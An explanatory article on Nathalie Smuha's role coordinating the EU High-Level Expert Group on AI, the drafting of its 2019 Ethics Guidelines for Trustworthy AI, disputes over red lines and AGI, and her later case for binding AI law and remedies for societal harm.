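# Nathalie Smuha on the EU's AI Expert Group, Its Ethics Guidelines and the Turn to Binding Law

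## What was the EU's AI expert group, and what was Smuha's part in it?

Nathalie A. Smuha is a legal scholar and philosopher who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. From 2018 until July 2019 she coordinated the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG, below "the expert group"), a panel of 52 people who advised the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU). In April 2019 the expert group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI ("the Guidelines"), a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI. Smuha described the drafting in a law journal the same year. She has since argued for binding rules on AI and criticised the ones the EU adopted.

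### The 2018 strategy and the founding of the group

In October 2017 the European Council, where the heads of the EU's national governments meet, invited the European Commission to propose a European approach to AI. The Commission responded with *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a strategy dated 25 April 2018. It had three aims, which Commission officials came to call pillars. The first was to increase investment in AI and its use by companies and public bodies. The second was to prepare for the social and economic changes AI would bring, through education, training and support for people changing jobs. The third was to ensure an ethical and legal framework in line with the EU's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

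Much of the strategy concerned investment. The Commission estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4 to 3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. It estimated public and private spending on AI research and development in the EU at €4 to 5 billion for 2017, and wanted that to rise to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. Ethics also had a commercial purpose, because the Commission expected technology built on EU values to give Europe a competitive edge. The ethics guidelines were one item under the strategy's ethical and legal pillar, alongside guidance on product liability.

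Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the EU needed its own guidelines in terms of the single market. Denmark, Finland, Germany and the UK, then still a member state, had all started work on AI ethics, and so had several international bodies and private initiatives. A company selling across the EU could not tell which set of principles to follow. The European Commission gave much the same reason in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), where it wrote of an ethical "level playing field" across the member states.

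The call for experts opened on 9 March 2018, before the strategy was out, and closed on 9 April, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the group's entry in the Commission's register. The Commission chose 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, and they first met in Brussels on 27 June. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) record that Khalil Rouhana, deputy director-general of DG Connect, the Commission department for digital policy, chaired the opening and explained the mandate. His colleague Lucilla Sioli went through the timetable and the division of the members into two working groups. Rouhana then announced that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, one of the 52, would chair the expert group from that point on.

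Each working group prepared its own document. The Guidelines were for "AI practitioners", which the expert group defined as people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, excluding consumers and other end users. The Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI ("the Recommendations"), which followed on 26 June 2019, were for the EU institutions and the member states, and covered public policy, including possible new law. The mandate therefore kept regulation out of the ethics document. At the first meeting, a participant asked for the mandate to reflect the need for a legal framework alongside the ethical one, to protect consumers, and the Commission agreed that implementation would have to cover legal protections.

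### What an expert group can do

The expert group could not make law. The register entry that EU Monitor reproduces classes it as informal and temporary, and says it was to "advise" the Commission on next steps, "support" it in reaching a wider public, "propose" ethics guidelines and help prepare legislative proposals. For one of the group's ideas to become law, the Commission would usually have to propose it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, would then have to agree.

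Smuha writes that the Commission had around 700 active expert groups at the time and did not have to follow their advice. Their reports often inspire policy but only rarely become the subject of a Communication, a formal policy statement that needs agreement across the whole Commission. The Commission published a Communication on the Guidelines on 8 April 2019, the day they appeared, supporting their seven requirements and encouraging developers and users of AI to apply them. This gave the Guidelines political backing but did not make them binding, and they remained the work of the expert group.

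The Commission later extended the mandate by a year. The group finished in July 2020, after delivering a revised assessment list and a paper applying the Recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing. The Commission afterwards described the seven requirements as a guide for its upcoming AI legislation.

### How the Guidelines are built

The Guidelines begin by defining trustworthy AI as lawful, meaning that it complies with all applicable law; ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and socially, because a system can do harm even when its makers mean well. The definition covers both the system and the people and organisations around it. The expert group largely took legal compliance for granted. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), released for consultation that December, states the assumption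 that developers, deployers and users already obey the law, and the guidance itself is about ethics and robustness.

Three chapters follow, each more concrete than the one before. The first sets out four principles that the expert group drew from the Charter and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means roughly that people should be able to find out what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions.

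The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements. Condensed from the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they are:

- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and a human can supervise the system
- technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong
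- privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, checks the quality of its data and controls who has access
- transparency: people can trace and understand the system's decisions, and they know that they are dealing with AI
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities
- societal and environmental well-being: developers and users consider the effects on society, the environment and future generations
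- accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people can obtain redress

The December draft had five principles and ten requirements. In the final text, the expert group dropped beneficence ("do good") as a separate principle and combined several requirements, for example by merging robustness and safety. Societal and environmental well-being was not a separate requirement in the draft.

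The third chapter is the assessment list, a set of questions under each requirement. Transparency shows how the levels connect. It is based on the principle of explicability, and the expert group divided it into traceability, explainability and communication. Communication includes making people aware that they are interacting with an AI system. In the assessment list, this becomes the question of whether the organisation has told users, through a disclaimer or otherwise, that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. A firm that runs a customer service chatbot can answer yes or no, and if the answer is no, it knows what to fix. It would find it much harder to say whether it respects explicability. However, the Guidelines do not oblige the firm to ask the question, and no outside body checks the answer.

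Smuha presents this last step, from principle to practice, as the expert group's main task. Many lists of AI principles already existed, and the aim was to keep adherence to this one from becoming "an empty PR-exercise". The group warned in the draft that no assessment list would ever be exhaustive and that Trustworthy AI was not a matter of ticking boxes. It published a test version of the list in April 2019, which organisations tried out between 26 June and 1 December 2019. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), came out in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool.

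A closing section of the Guidelines gives examples of beneficial uses of AI and of uses that need special care, which it calls "critical concerns". These concerns include covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons.

### Smuha's career and her job as coordinator

Smuha has bachelor's and master's degrees in both law and philosophy and a doctorate in law from KU Leuven in Belgium, and a master of laws from the University of Chicago, according to her faculty page, the University of Toronto's *Nathalie A. Smuha*. She practised as a member of the Brussels and New York Bars. She worked at an international law firm and then at DG Connect, according to an earlier biography, Internet Policy Review's *Nathalie A. Smuha*.

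When her article appeared in 2019, she was back at KU Leuven as a researcher and assistant lecturer. She later became a postdoctoral fellow and part-time assistant professor there, and taught at New York University and Columbia. On 1 August 2025 she became an assistant professor of law at the University of Toronto, according to the university's announcement, *Jackman Law welcomes Assistant Professor Nathalie A. Smuha* (2025). Some biographies still place her in Leuven. In 2025 Cambridge University Press published her book *Algorithmic Rule by Law*, on how the use of algorithms in the public sector erodes the rule of law, and a handbook she edited on the law, ethics and policy of AI.

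She has continued to advise public bodies. She was an independent expert on the AI committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The OECD's *Nathalie Smuha* lists her as a member of the organisation's network of AI experts and its group on AI, data and privacy. Columbia Law School's *Nathalie Smuha* lists work for UNESCO on AI in education.

The public record of what she did as coordinator is thin. The European Commission's minutes of the first meeting list Smuha among the Commission staff, under DG Connect, and not among the group's 52 members (44 present, eight absent). She gave one presentation that day, on the European AI Alliance, an online forum where the public could follow and comment on the group's work. About a thousand people had already signed up, and the group's members were asked to take an active part. Six months later, the front of the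 December draft listed her as "AI HLEG Coordinator" and contact person, with a Commission e-mail address.

Smuha was an official who served the expert group but was neither a member nor its chair, and the decision to adopt the Guidelines belonged to the members. Her work between meetings is harder to establish. In the draft, the AI HLEG credited Commission staff with having "facilitated the preparation" of the text, while taking sole responsibility for its contents. That could mean anything from arranging meetings to editing the text. Commission staff certainly had some hand in the agenda, since at the first meeting members split into discussion groups arranged in advance, with notes suggesting priorities and questions to answer. The minutes do not identify who wrote those notes. Smuha's article and her biographies describe her role only as coordinating the group or its work, so there is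 no good basis for calling her an author of the Guidelines, or for ruling out that she worked on the wording.

### Smuha as a witness

Smuha is a valuable source on the history of the Guidelines. She worked with the expert group from its first meeting until after the Guidelines came out, knew its rules of procedure, and reports things an outsider would have trouble learning, such as which subject the members were still arguing about in the last hour of their last meeting. She was not a member herself, so she was not defending a position she had held as one.

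She had, however, worked for the institution whose project she was describing. DG Connect ran the expert group, and the article was ready for publication in August 2019, only weeks after she had stopped coordinating the group. Her connection may have gone beyond the group. CPDP's *Nathalie Smuha*, a speaker biography for a data protection conference, credits her with having "contributed to Europe's AI strategy", but doesn't specify how. Smuha is not a disinterested observer, but she is open about the job. In the first footnote she gives her former role and adds that she "writes in her own name", meaning that readers should not take her views for the Commission's.

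The article reflects Smuha's involvement in the group. She calls the Guidelines and the founding of the group "an important leap", and she describes criticism of the group for producing non-binding guidelines as "misplaced or, at the very least, wrongly addressed", because the Commission had asked for them. But she also includes two points that an official defence would probably have left out. She reports that the timetable drew heavy criticism from within the group, and she leaves open whether the Commission will make proper use of the trial of the assessment list.

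Her factual statements about procedure are mostly easy to check, and the errors are small. She dates the first meeting to 28 June 2018, but the minutes and Sioli's *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI* both give 27 June. She also puts the October 2018 meeting in 2019, an obvious misprint. Her judgements need more caution, above all on how well 52 people with different interests managed to agree, because she had helped to run the process and the members may remember it differently. Her later criticism of the AI Act, the binding law that the Commission proposed in 2021, suggests that she felt no lasting duty to defend her former employer, but it is weaker evidence of how free she felt in the summer of 2019.

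## How does she say the Guidelines were written, and do members agree?

The expert group had nine months to write the Guidelines. The Commission wanted a first draft by the end of 2018, six months after the first meeting, and a revised text in March 2019. Smuha writes that this was a normal deadline for a Commission expert group, but this group was unusually large and had two reports to produce. She compares it with a group on digital change and the labour market, which also had nine months but only nine members. She still defends the short deadline, because there were more and more reports of AI being used unethically, often by developers who did not know better, and because other governments and organisations were competing to lead on AI ethics.

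### From subgroups to a public draft

The members met in person nine times before they adopted the text, and worked online in between. They started from a statement on AI by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, another body that advises the Commission. A representative of that group presented the statement at the first meeting.

By October, small subgroups were doing the drafting. In its slides for a two-day meeting in Helsinki, the AI HLEG (2018) divided the Guidelines into four chapters, each led by two members as rapporteurs. Nozha Boujemaa, one of the group's vice-chairs, coordinated the work. The deadlines were 21 October, 16 November and 3 December.

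The slides also show that members had to send Smuha their draft sections by 21 October, after which a "master version" would go round for comments. According to the AI HLEG (2018) slides for the meeting on 8 November, members who had not yet joined a subgroup were to contact her, and she would put them in touch with its rapporteurs. The slides do not show whether she edited the drafts she collected.

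The Guidelines took priority over the Recommendations. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group broke off its discussion of new laws in November because it feared the Guidelines would be late. Their article, *No red lines*, is based on interviews with members and was published in English by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. Smuha mentions the burden of writing two reports but not that the discussion of laws was interrupted.

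The draft came out on 18 December 2018, four days after the group's last meeting of the year. DataEthics' *EC High Level AI Expert Group Publishes First Draft of Ethics Guidelines* gave 18 January as the closing date for comments, but the consultation stayed open until 1 February, according to the AI HLEG page on the draft. It lasted just over six weeks, including Christmas. More than 500 commenters replied through an online form. On 22 January the expert group also heard from representatives of the member states.

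Smuha reports that many of the comments agreed. Commenters wanted the chapters to fit together better and to say more about how ethical problems vary with context. They also found the draft's aim of Trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow, since a system built elsewhere can harm people in Europe just as easily. Others complained that the draft confused law with ethics, which led the expert group to make "lawful" a separate component of Trustworthy AI. Comments on some subjects conflicted. For example, some readers found the tone too negative about AI, while others found it too optimistic. The expert group published a summary of the comments and its responses with the final text.

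### Fundamental rights and trade-offs

The members came from different professions and sometimes used the same word differently. Smuha gives the example of "bias", which means one thing to a computer scientist and another to an ethicist. She describes the decision to build the Guidelines on fundamental rights as an important step towards common ground. She considers human rights among the best candidates for a universal morality, so a framework based on them also had a better chance of acceptance outside Europe. She concedes that countries do not enforce these rights equally.

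In the December draft, the AI HLEG argued more practically that the EU's decades of experience in applying fundamental rights would make the guidance more predictable for users, investors and innovators. The draft also showed how to turn a right into something a developer can act on. The right to dignity means that every human being has inherent worth, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To make those choices, they need enough information about a system to decide whether to use it, and so the developer has to obtain informed consent.

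Principles derived in this way can still conflict. In one of the draft's examples, correcting bias may clash with protecting privacy. A company that wants to know whether its recruitment software disadvantages an ethnic minority may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which it would otherwise have good reason not to collect. The draft offered little help with such cases. It said there was "no set way" to deal with them, and advised organisations to go back to the underlying rights and consult an ethics expert.

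Commenters asked for more on trade-offs, and the expert group added a section on them. Inside Privacy (2019), a law firm's blog, gives the example of counter-terrorism, where preventing harm may conflict with autonomy and privacy. Under the final Guidelines, organisations should settle such conflicts by reasoning from evidence, not by intuition. The Guidelines also set a limit, which Smuha quotes at length: some rights, including human dignity, are absolute, and nobody may balance them against other aims. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form".

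In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a reply to Smuha in the same journal, Molavi Vasse'i (2019) argued that the Commission could have relied directly on human rights law instead of ordering new guidelines that name conflicts between rights but leave them unresolved. Human rights law already has a structured method for resolving such conflicts. The criticism is fair for ordinary conflicts, where the Guidelines tell an organisation to reflect carefully but not how much privacy to give up for how much safety, but less fair for extreme cases, where the final text tells the organisation to stop. Even then, the organisation decides whether its own case is extreme, and the words "in that form" allow it to try again with a different design.

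### The untested assessment list

The first two chapters had been through months of discussion, but nobody had tried the third chapter's assessment list on a real system. The expert group had originally planned to test it on a few use cases before publishing it, and had promised in the draft that the final version would include worked examples. There was no time for this, and Smuha writes that members were sceptical about releasing the list by the deadline.

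They solved this by publishing the list as a pilot version and asking the Commission to organise the trial afterwards. The Commission agreed, which gave the expert group until 2020 to finish the chapter. Smuha adds a reason of principle. Members had agreed on one set of principles and requirements for all AI systems, but did not think one list of questions would suit every use.

According to the European Commission, organisations could take part in the trial by answering a survey, by giving an in-depth interview if the organisers selected them, or by uploading comments and examples of good practice to the European AI Alliance. More than 450 had registered by the autumn of 2019, according to Molavi Vasse'i. The trial led to ALTAI, the revised list of July 2020, which came slightly later than Smuha had expected and was still a self-assessment.

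### Who sat in the group

Smuha says the group's two main difficulties were its deadline and its composition. She sees its diversity as a strength that made agreement harder. The 52 members came from 28 countries, 44% were women, and they included academics from several disciplines, consumer organisations, other NGOs, trade unions and companies. She argues that companies had to be included because they would be applying the Guidelines and knew how AI worked in practice.

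Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, including Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With trade associations, industry had 26 members, half the group. By comparison, they counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. They also pointed out that the software company SAP had three links to the group: an employee, a trade association it belonged to, and the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on its supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that the group was "too industry-dominated" and did not properly reflect its mandate. She found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

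Molavi Vasse'i disagreed with Smuha, arguing that diversity depends on the balance between interests as well as on their presence. The figures in the reply largely repeat Klöver and Fanta's, so they are not an independent count.

These numbers are consistent with Smuha's, since a group can have members from 28 countries and many disciplines and still draw half of them from industry. But she gives figures only for nationality and gender, not for the industry share.

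Smuha answers the charge of domination by arguing that no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the rest, because the expert group had to adopt its documents by consensus and not by vote. Any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, though nobody did. However, she explains in a footnote that under the standard rules for such groups, a vote follows if consensus fails, so the protection was weaker than her main text suggests.

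The members approved the document as a whole, but according to its first page they did not necessarily agree with every statement in it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, signed it and then attacked it in a newspaper article. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints parts of the article, in which he calls the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also calls them the best in the world on the subject, which may be why he signed. Sabine Theresia Köszegi, a professor of labour science in Vienna and another member, was much more positive about the project, but she described the discussions as "intense, difficult and at times emotional".

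The drafting jobs were more mixed than one would expect from the headcount. The October slides give only first names, but most of the people can be identified from the European Commission's minutes of the first meeting. Pachl shared the Recommendations' chapter on regulation with Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl was also one of the two rapporteurs for the checklist that became the assessment list. Both sides therefore did some of the drafting. Judging whether industry had too much influence requires looking at what happened to particular passages, and the clearest case is the passage on red lines.

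### The red lines

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the expert group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. He said industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the document. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Pachl gave a similar account and said Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl did not want to comment.

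The first part of this story is well documented. In the Helsinki slides, "Red Lines" is the fourth chapter of the Guidelines and its rapporteurs are "Thomas & Urs". The AI HLEG (2018) agenda for 8 November still has a three-hour session for their subgroup. Some members had already raised the idea of limits at the first meeting, with military systems in mind.

By 18 December the chapter had been replaced by a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI" at the end of the draft's first chapter. The section covered essentially the subjects on Metzinger's list and added longer-term concerns. The expert group had therefore kept the subjects but dropped the prohibition. It did this within six weeks, before the public had seen any of the text, so the consultation cannot have been the cause.

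In the draft, the expert group wrote that it "did not reach agreement" on how far these uses raised concerns, and asked the public for help. It took two positions on citizen scoring. In the chapter's list of rights, it wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which is effectively a red line, though not labelled as one. Five pages later, it called large-scale scoring by public authorities a danger, "especially" when it was disproportionate or breached fundamental rights. The final version moved the critical concerns to the end of the third chapter, where, as Inside Privacy summarises it, the Guidelines call for a proportionate approach and a careful ethical and legal assessment.

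Metzinger went too far when he said that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles, because its passage on trade-offs treats human dignity as non-negotiable. But he was right that it set no red lines on uses of AI. With a red line, developers would know in advance that a certain kind of system is off limits, whereas under the trade-off passage they have to work this out case by case.

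It is harder to establish who removed the red lines. The evidence against industry comes from two members, Metzinger and Pachl, who both criticised the outcome and spoke to the same journalists. Molavi Vasse'i tells the same story but takes it from Metzinger. The slides, the agenda and the draft do not show who objected. Industry was also not simply on one side, since Bergmann worked for a company and helped to write the list. Still, Metzinger and Pachl were in a position to know, and their account fits the timing.

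It also fits the consensus rule. When a group needs general agreement, a member has to persuade everyone to add something, so others can keep it out just by continuing to object. Smuha can therefore be right that no bloc could force its own text on the others, even if Metzinger is right that industry representatives kept red lines out.

Smuha does not mention any of this in her article, and she never uses the words "red lines". She refers to the critical concerns as part of the finished Guidelines and notes that the Recommendations later called for exploring binding rules on the expert group's concerns, but she does not say that the critical concerns began as a chapter of prohibitions. She must have known about the chapter, since the rapporteurs were supposed to send her their drafts. Her account does not contradict Metzinger's, but it leaves out the dispute that mattered most to him.

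### Artificial general intelligence

Smuha describes a dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can understand or learn any intellectual task a human can, and artificial moral agents, systems that would make their own moral judgements and act on them. She writes that this point caused more discussion than any other, and that members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting before the Guidelines were adopted. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserved attention, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were real examples of such risks. The public comments were just as divided.

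The December draft had a subsection on the subject, with a note that it had been "highly controversial". It named three possibilities: AI with subjective experience, artificial moral agents, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The draft said these then seemed very unlikely, but argued that the harm could be great enough to justify research. A conscious system might suffer, for example, and a self-improving one might lose the values its designers had given it.

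Only a footnote remained in the final text, saying that some members regarded such developments as possible long-term risks and that "many others consider this unrealistic". Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, writes that he and Metzinger worked on passages for the Guidelines late in the process, without success, and that he shares Metzinger's disappointment with the result. Metzinger's complaint that the Guidelines "ignore long-term risks" is only a slight exaggeration.

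Smuha adds that on the most controversial points, including AGI and the principle of beneficence, the divisions often did not follow stakeholder groups. Klöver and Fanta's account supports her. They report that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the expert group if the long-term concerns stayed in. Both were academics working on ethics, as was Metzinger, who was on the other side. Losing Dignum and Floridi would have been awkward because the draft had taken its five principles from AI4People, a project whose report they had helped write.

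Klöver and Fanta do not say who told them about the threat, and neither academic seems to have confirmed or denied it in public. In his May 2019 article *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, Floridi defends the Guidelines as the closest thing the EU had to an authoritative standard and cites Metzinger among their critics, but he does not discuss AGI or any threat to withdraw. He also discloses that Google had funded some of his research, so academics and industry were less separate than the membership categories suggest.

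Smuha and the critics largely agree on this point. She confirms that the fight took place, the critics supply names and a possible reason for its outcome, and the two texts show the result. The report of the threat is the weakest part of the story, but her claim about the divisions does not depend on it, because although Metzinger blamed industry for the loss of the red lines, Klöver and Fanta describe academics on both sides of the AGI dispute.

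## Why did she hold that ethics guidelines need binding law beside them?

Metzinger complained about what the Guidelines left out. Other critics objected that they were voluntary and suspected ethics washing, which Smuha defines in her 2019 article as using adherence to ethical principles as a "substitute" for regulation, specifically to avoid binding rules. The suspicion was common at the time. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) subtitled their *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* "An End to Ethics ...". Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, later co-wrote with Smuha.

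### The argument of 2019

Smuha's position is that governing AI takes both ethics and law, that neither is sufficient, and that neither can replace the other.

She relies on the Guidelines for the claim that law is not enough. Laws can lag behind technology, conflict with ethical norms or be poorly suited to some problems, so a system can be legal and still be unethical. She argues less for the claim that ethics is not enough, perhaps because it seemed obvious. Ethics guidelines are voluntary, so an unwilling organisation can ignore them or use them for publicity. If both claims are right, ethics and law have different gaps, and more of one will not make up for a lack of the other. Smuha adds that they can improve each other, since ethical principles can inspire legal duties.

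OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize “ethics” over human rights?* argues against the view that ethics requires more of an organisation than the law does. It says that companies and governments can easily bend ethics to their own agenda, and that anyone who disagrees has little recourse. Smuha could accept this, since it is a reason to want law as well. But it counts against publishing the ethics guidelines first and leaving the law for later, as the Commission did.

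### The legal task force

Some commenters complained that the December draft confused law with ethics. They were also accusing it of ethics washing, since the text seemed to them to suggest that one could replace the other. The expert group set up a small "legal task force" to go through the text and remove that risk.

In the draft, Trustworthy AI had two components. The first combined fundamental rights, applicable regulation and ethical principles, and the second was technical robustness. A reader could conclude that obeying the law was one ethical consideration among several. The final version split the first component into "lawful" and "ethical", so a system has to be both. The expert group also clarified the status of fundamental rights, which can mean moral entitlements that everyone has or rights that a court can enforce. It stressed that many of its principles were already law, and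 repeated that the Guidelines were not meant to replace or deter "any form of current or future policymaking or regulation".

These edits address the complaint about wording, but they do less about ethics washing as Smuha defines it, because that depends on how people use the document. Even with a disclaimer, a company could still advertise its commitment to the Guidelines while lobbying against a law.

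### Her reply to critics of the mandate

Some critics attacked the mandate because it asked only for non-binding guidelines. Smuha replied that the expert group had done what the Commission asked. That is a good defence of the group, but not of the Commission, which wrote the mandate. By calling the criticism "wrongly addressed", she more or less concedes that it might properly be directed at the Commission.

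She also accuses these critics of conflating ethics and law themselves, since they blame an ethics document for not being a law. The accusation is fair when made against anyone who expected the Guidelines to do the job of a statute. But a critic can understand the difference and still think the Commission should have started with one.

Smuha then defends the Commission. She compares looking only at the Guidelines to walking through a flowering meadow and looking at a single flower. Many EU laws already applied to AI, the EU reviews its laws periodically, and the Commission was speeding up some reviews because of new technologies. In 2018, for example, it had set up another expert group, partly to assess whether the EU's Product Liability Directive needed revising. Smuha also writes that "no moratorium on new regulation was ever pronounced". She adds in a footnote that Ursula von der Leyen,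 the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office.

Most of this is weaker than it looks. Laws did apply to AI, but the dispute was over whether they were adequate. A government can also avoid legislating without declaring a moratorium, by proposing no laws. Von der Leyen's promise is better evidence, but she made it in July 2019, three months after the Guidelines came out, so it is little guide to what the Commission intended in 2018.

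Smuha's best evidence is the other half of the expert group's mandate, the Recommendations. If the Commission had wanted ethics to replace law, it would have had little reason to ask the same group for advice on new laws, although asking did not oblige it to act on that advice.

### What the Recommendations asked for

Smuha and Yeung point out in *The European Union's AI Act* (2025) that the Recommendations attracted much less attention than the Guidelines. In the Recommendations, the expert group wanted public bodies to have a duty to follow the Guidelines. For private companies, it asked the Commission to consider new legal duties where an AI system could have a significant impact on human lives. Companies would have to make such a system traceable, so that others could reconstruct how it was built and how it reached its results. They would also have to let auditors examine it, accept oversight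 before putting it into use, assess its effect on fundamental rights, consult stakeholders and offer effective redress.

The group also called for exploring binding rules on the issues in the critical concerns section, which had replaced the red lines. For "unacceptable" risks, it recommended a precautionary approach, which means acting against a serious threat before the evidence is complete.

Several of these duties came straight from the Guidelines, which is what Smuha means when she says that ethics can inspire law. In April 2019 a company could choose whether to keep records that made its system traceable, but a law based on the Recommendations would require it to keep them.

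The Recommendations also fill a gap in her argument. Many EU laws already applied to AI, so even if ethics and law are both necessary, the case for new law depends on the further claim that existing laws were not enough. In the Recommendations, a group that included more than 20 companies asked the Commission to consider adding to those laws.

Smuha was still cautious about legislation in 2019. She praised the trial of the assessment list for its "regulatory humility", meaning that the EU would learn before it made rules. She also did not want new laws to needlessly hamper useful innovation. Her case for law became stronger and more specific over the next two years.

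### Human rights and regulatory competition

According to the abstract of *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance* in The Living Library, she argues that human rights can serve as a moral compass for AI. She rejects the objections that they are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. But she thinks that appealing to human rights is not enough, and calls for legal rules that make the rights concrete, better enforcement, and the social institutions that rights depend on. This goes beyond her 2019 argument, because human rights law is already binding. Her point is that binding law can also fail if it is too general to apply or nobody enforces it.

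Smuha (2021), in *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, then gave governments an economic reason to legislate. She argued that the first country to regulate AI could gain an advantage, although some people feared that strict rules would hold Europe back in the competition to develop it. Suppose country A sets requirements for AI systems. Companies in country B that want to sell in A must comply, at a cost that B's purely domestic companies avoid, so they lobby their own government for similar rules. By the time B adopts them, A's companies have already absorbed the cost, and A has set the standard. Her example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which several other countries have imitated.

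She notes that this works only if A has a large, open market. It therefore suits the EU better than a small country. It also assumes that B's exporters will lobby for stricter rules at home, though they could instead lobby A to relax its rules. In *AI regulation*, a later study of the same competition, Lancieri looks at how countries and companies use regulation strategically to protect their interests.

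Smuha doubts that competition between countries will reliably raise standards. Governments may cut protection to attract business, or ignore harm from systems they only export. International rules could prevent this, but if the rules were mistaken, every country would make the same mistake, with no alternative to compare. Here she quotes the expert group's warning in the Recommendations that "little evidence is available to inform policy-making" on AI. She prefers a mix of competition and cooperation, with common rules where one country's failure to regulate would harm others.

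Another of her points in the article weakens her earlier defence of the Commission. She writes that a government that decides not to regulate some aspect of AI by law has still made a regulatory choice, because it leaves the matter to the market, social norms and the people who design the technology. On that view, it hardly matters that the Commission never declared a moratorium. In a 2023 post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, she wrote that the regulatory race had at first consisted mainly of soft law such as the Guidelines, and that the stakes had since "changed significantly".

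### Harm to society

In September 2021 Smuha returned to the objection that human rights are too individualistic, and conceded part of it. She still holds in *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) that most human rights have a societal side, since everyone benefits when the law protects them. But to enforce a right in court, someone usually has to show that they personally suffered harm, and she argues that this leaves some of the damage done by AI without a remedy.

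Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and she classifies harms by whose interest is set back. One of her examples is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A person who suffers discrimination because of the system suffers individual harm. The people of colour subjected to it suffer collective harm, which is the sum of the harm to each of them. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, here that of living in a society that treats its citizens equally. A white person whom the system never scans has that interest too. The LSE blog post *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) later used the same classification.

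A successful lawsuit by one victim might get the system withdrawn and so protect everyone. Smuha gives three reasons why such lawsuits may never happen:

- The knowledge gap problem: people often do not know that an AI system has harmed them, or cannot prove it.
- The threshold problem: the harm to each person may be too small to justify going to court, even if the harm to society is large.
- The egocentrism problem: people may consent to a practice because they get something in return, without knowing or caring how it affects others.

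Her example of voter manipulation illustrates the egocentrism problem. A social media user agrees to share personal data in exchange for a free service. A political campaign can use what it learns from that data to target someone else, who never agreed to this. If this sways an election, it harms all voters, but the user has already given up some of the safeguards in data protection law.

Societal harm is also slow to appear and often builds up from many uses of AI that do little damage on their own. Many people and organisations may share responsibility for it, including the makers of a system's components, the staff who run the system and other organisations that use similar systems.

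### Remedies from environmental law

Pollution raises many of the same problems. It can cross borders and do its damage years later, and sometimes no single resident has a case worth bringing. EU environmental law therefore does not rely only on victims who sue. Smuha picks out three of its mechanisms and suggests an AI equivalent for each.

| Mechanism | In environmental law | Her equivalent for AI |
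|---|---|---|
| Public oversight | Assessment of a project's environmental impact before approval, with public participation | Published assessment of the impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with public comment, plus standards and audits |
| Public monitoring | The European Environment Agency provides independent information | A new or existing agency tracks how AI affects interests such as the rule of law |
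| Procedural rights | Anyone may request information, comment on decisions and challenge unlawful ones | The same rights over public bodies' AI systems, including those they buy from companies |

She describes how this would work for a public authority that wants to use AI in decisions such as those on welfare benefits. Before designing or buying the system, the authority would assess its impact, publish the assessment and invite comments. If it went ahead, the system would have to meet standards on matters such as record-keeping, bias and accuracy, and independent auditors could examine it in use. If the authority skipped the assessment, any member of society could challenge its decision, even without having suffered harm. Smuha also suggests exploring similar rights against private companies whose systems have become part of public life, such as social media platforms, while protecting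 legitimate business secrets.

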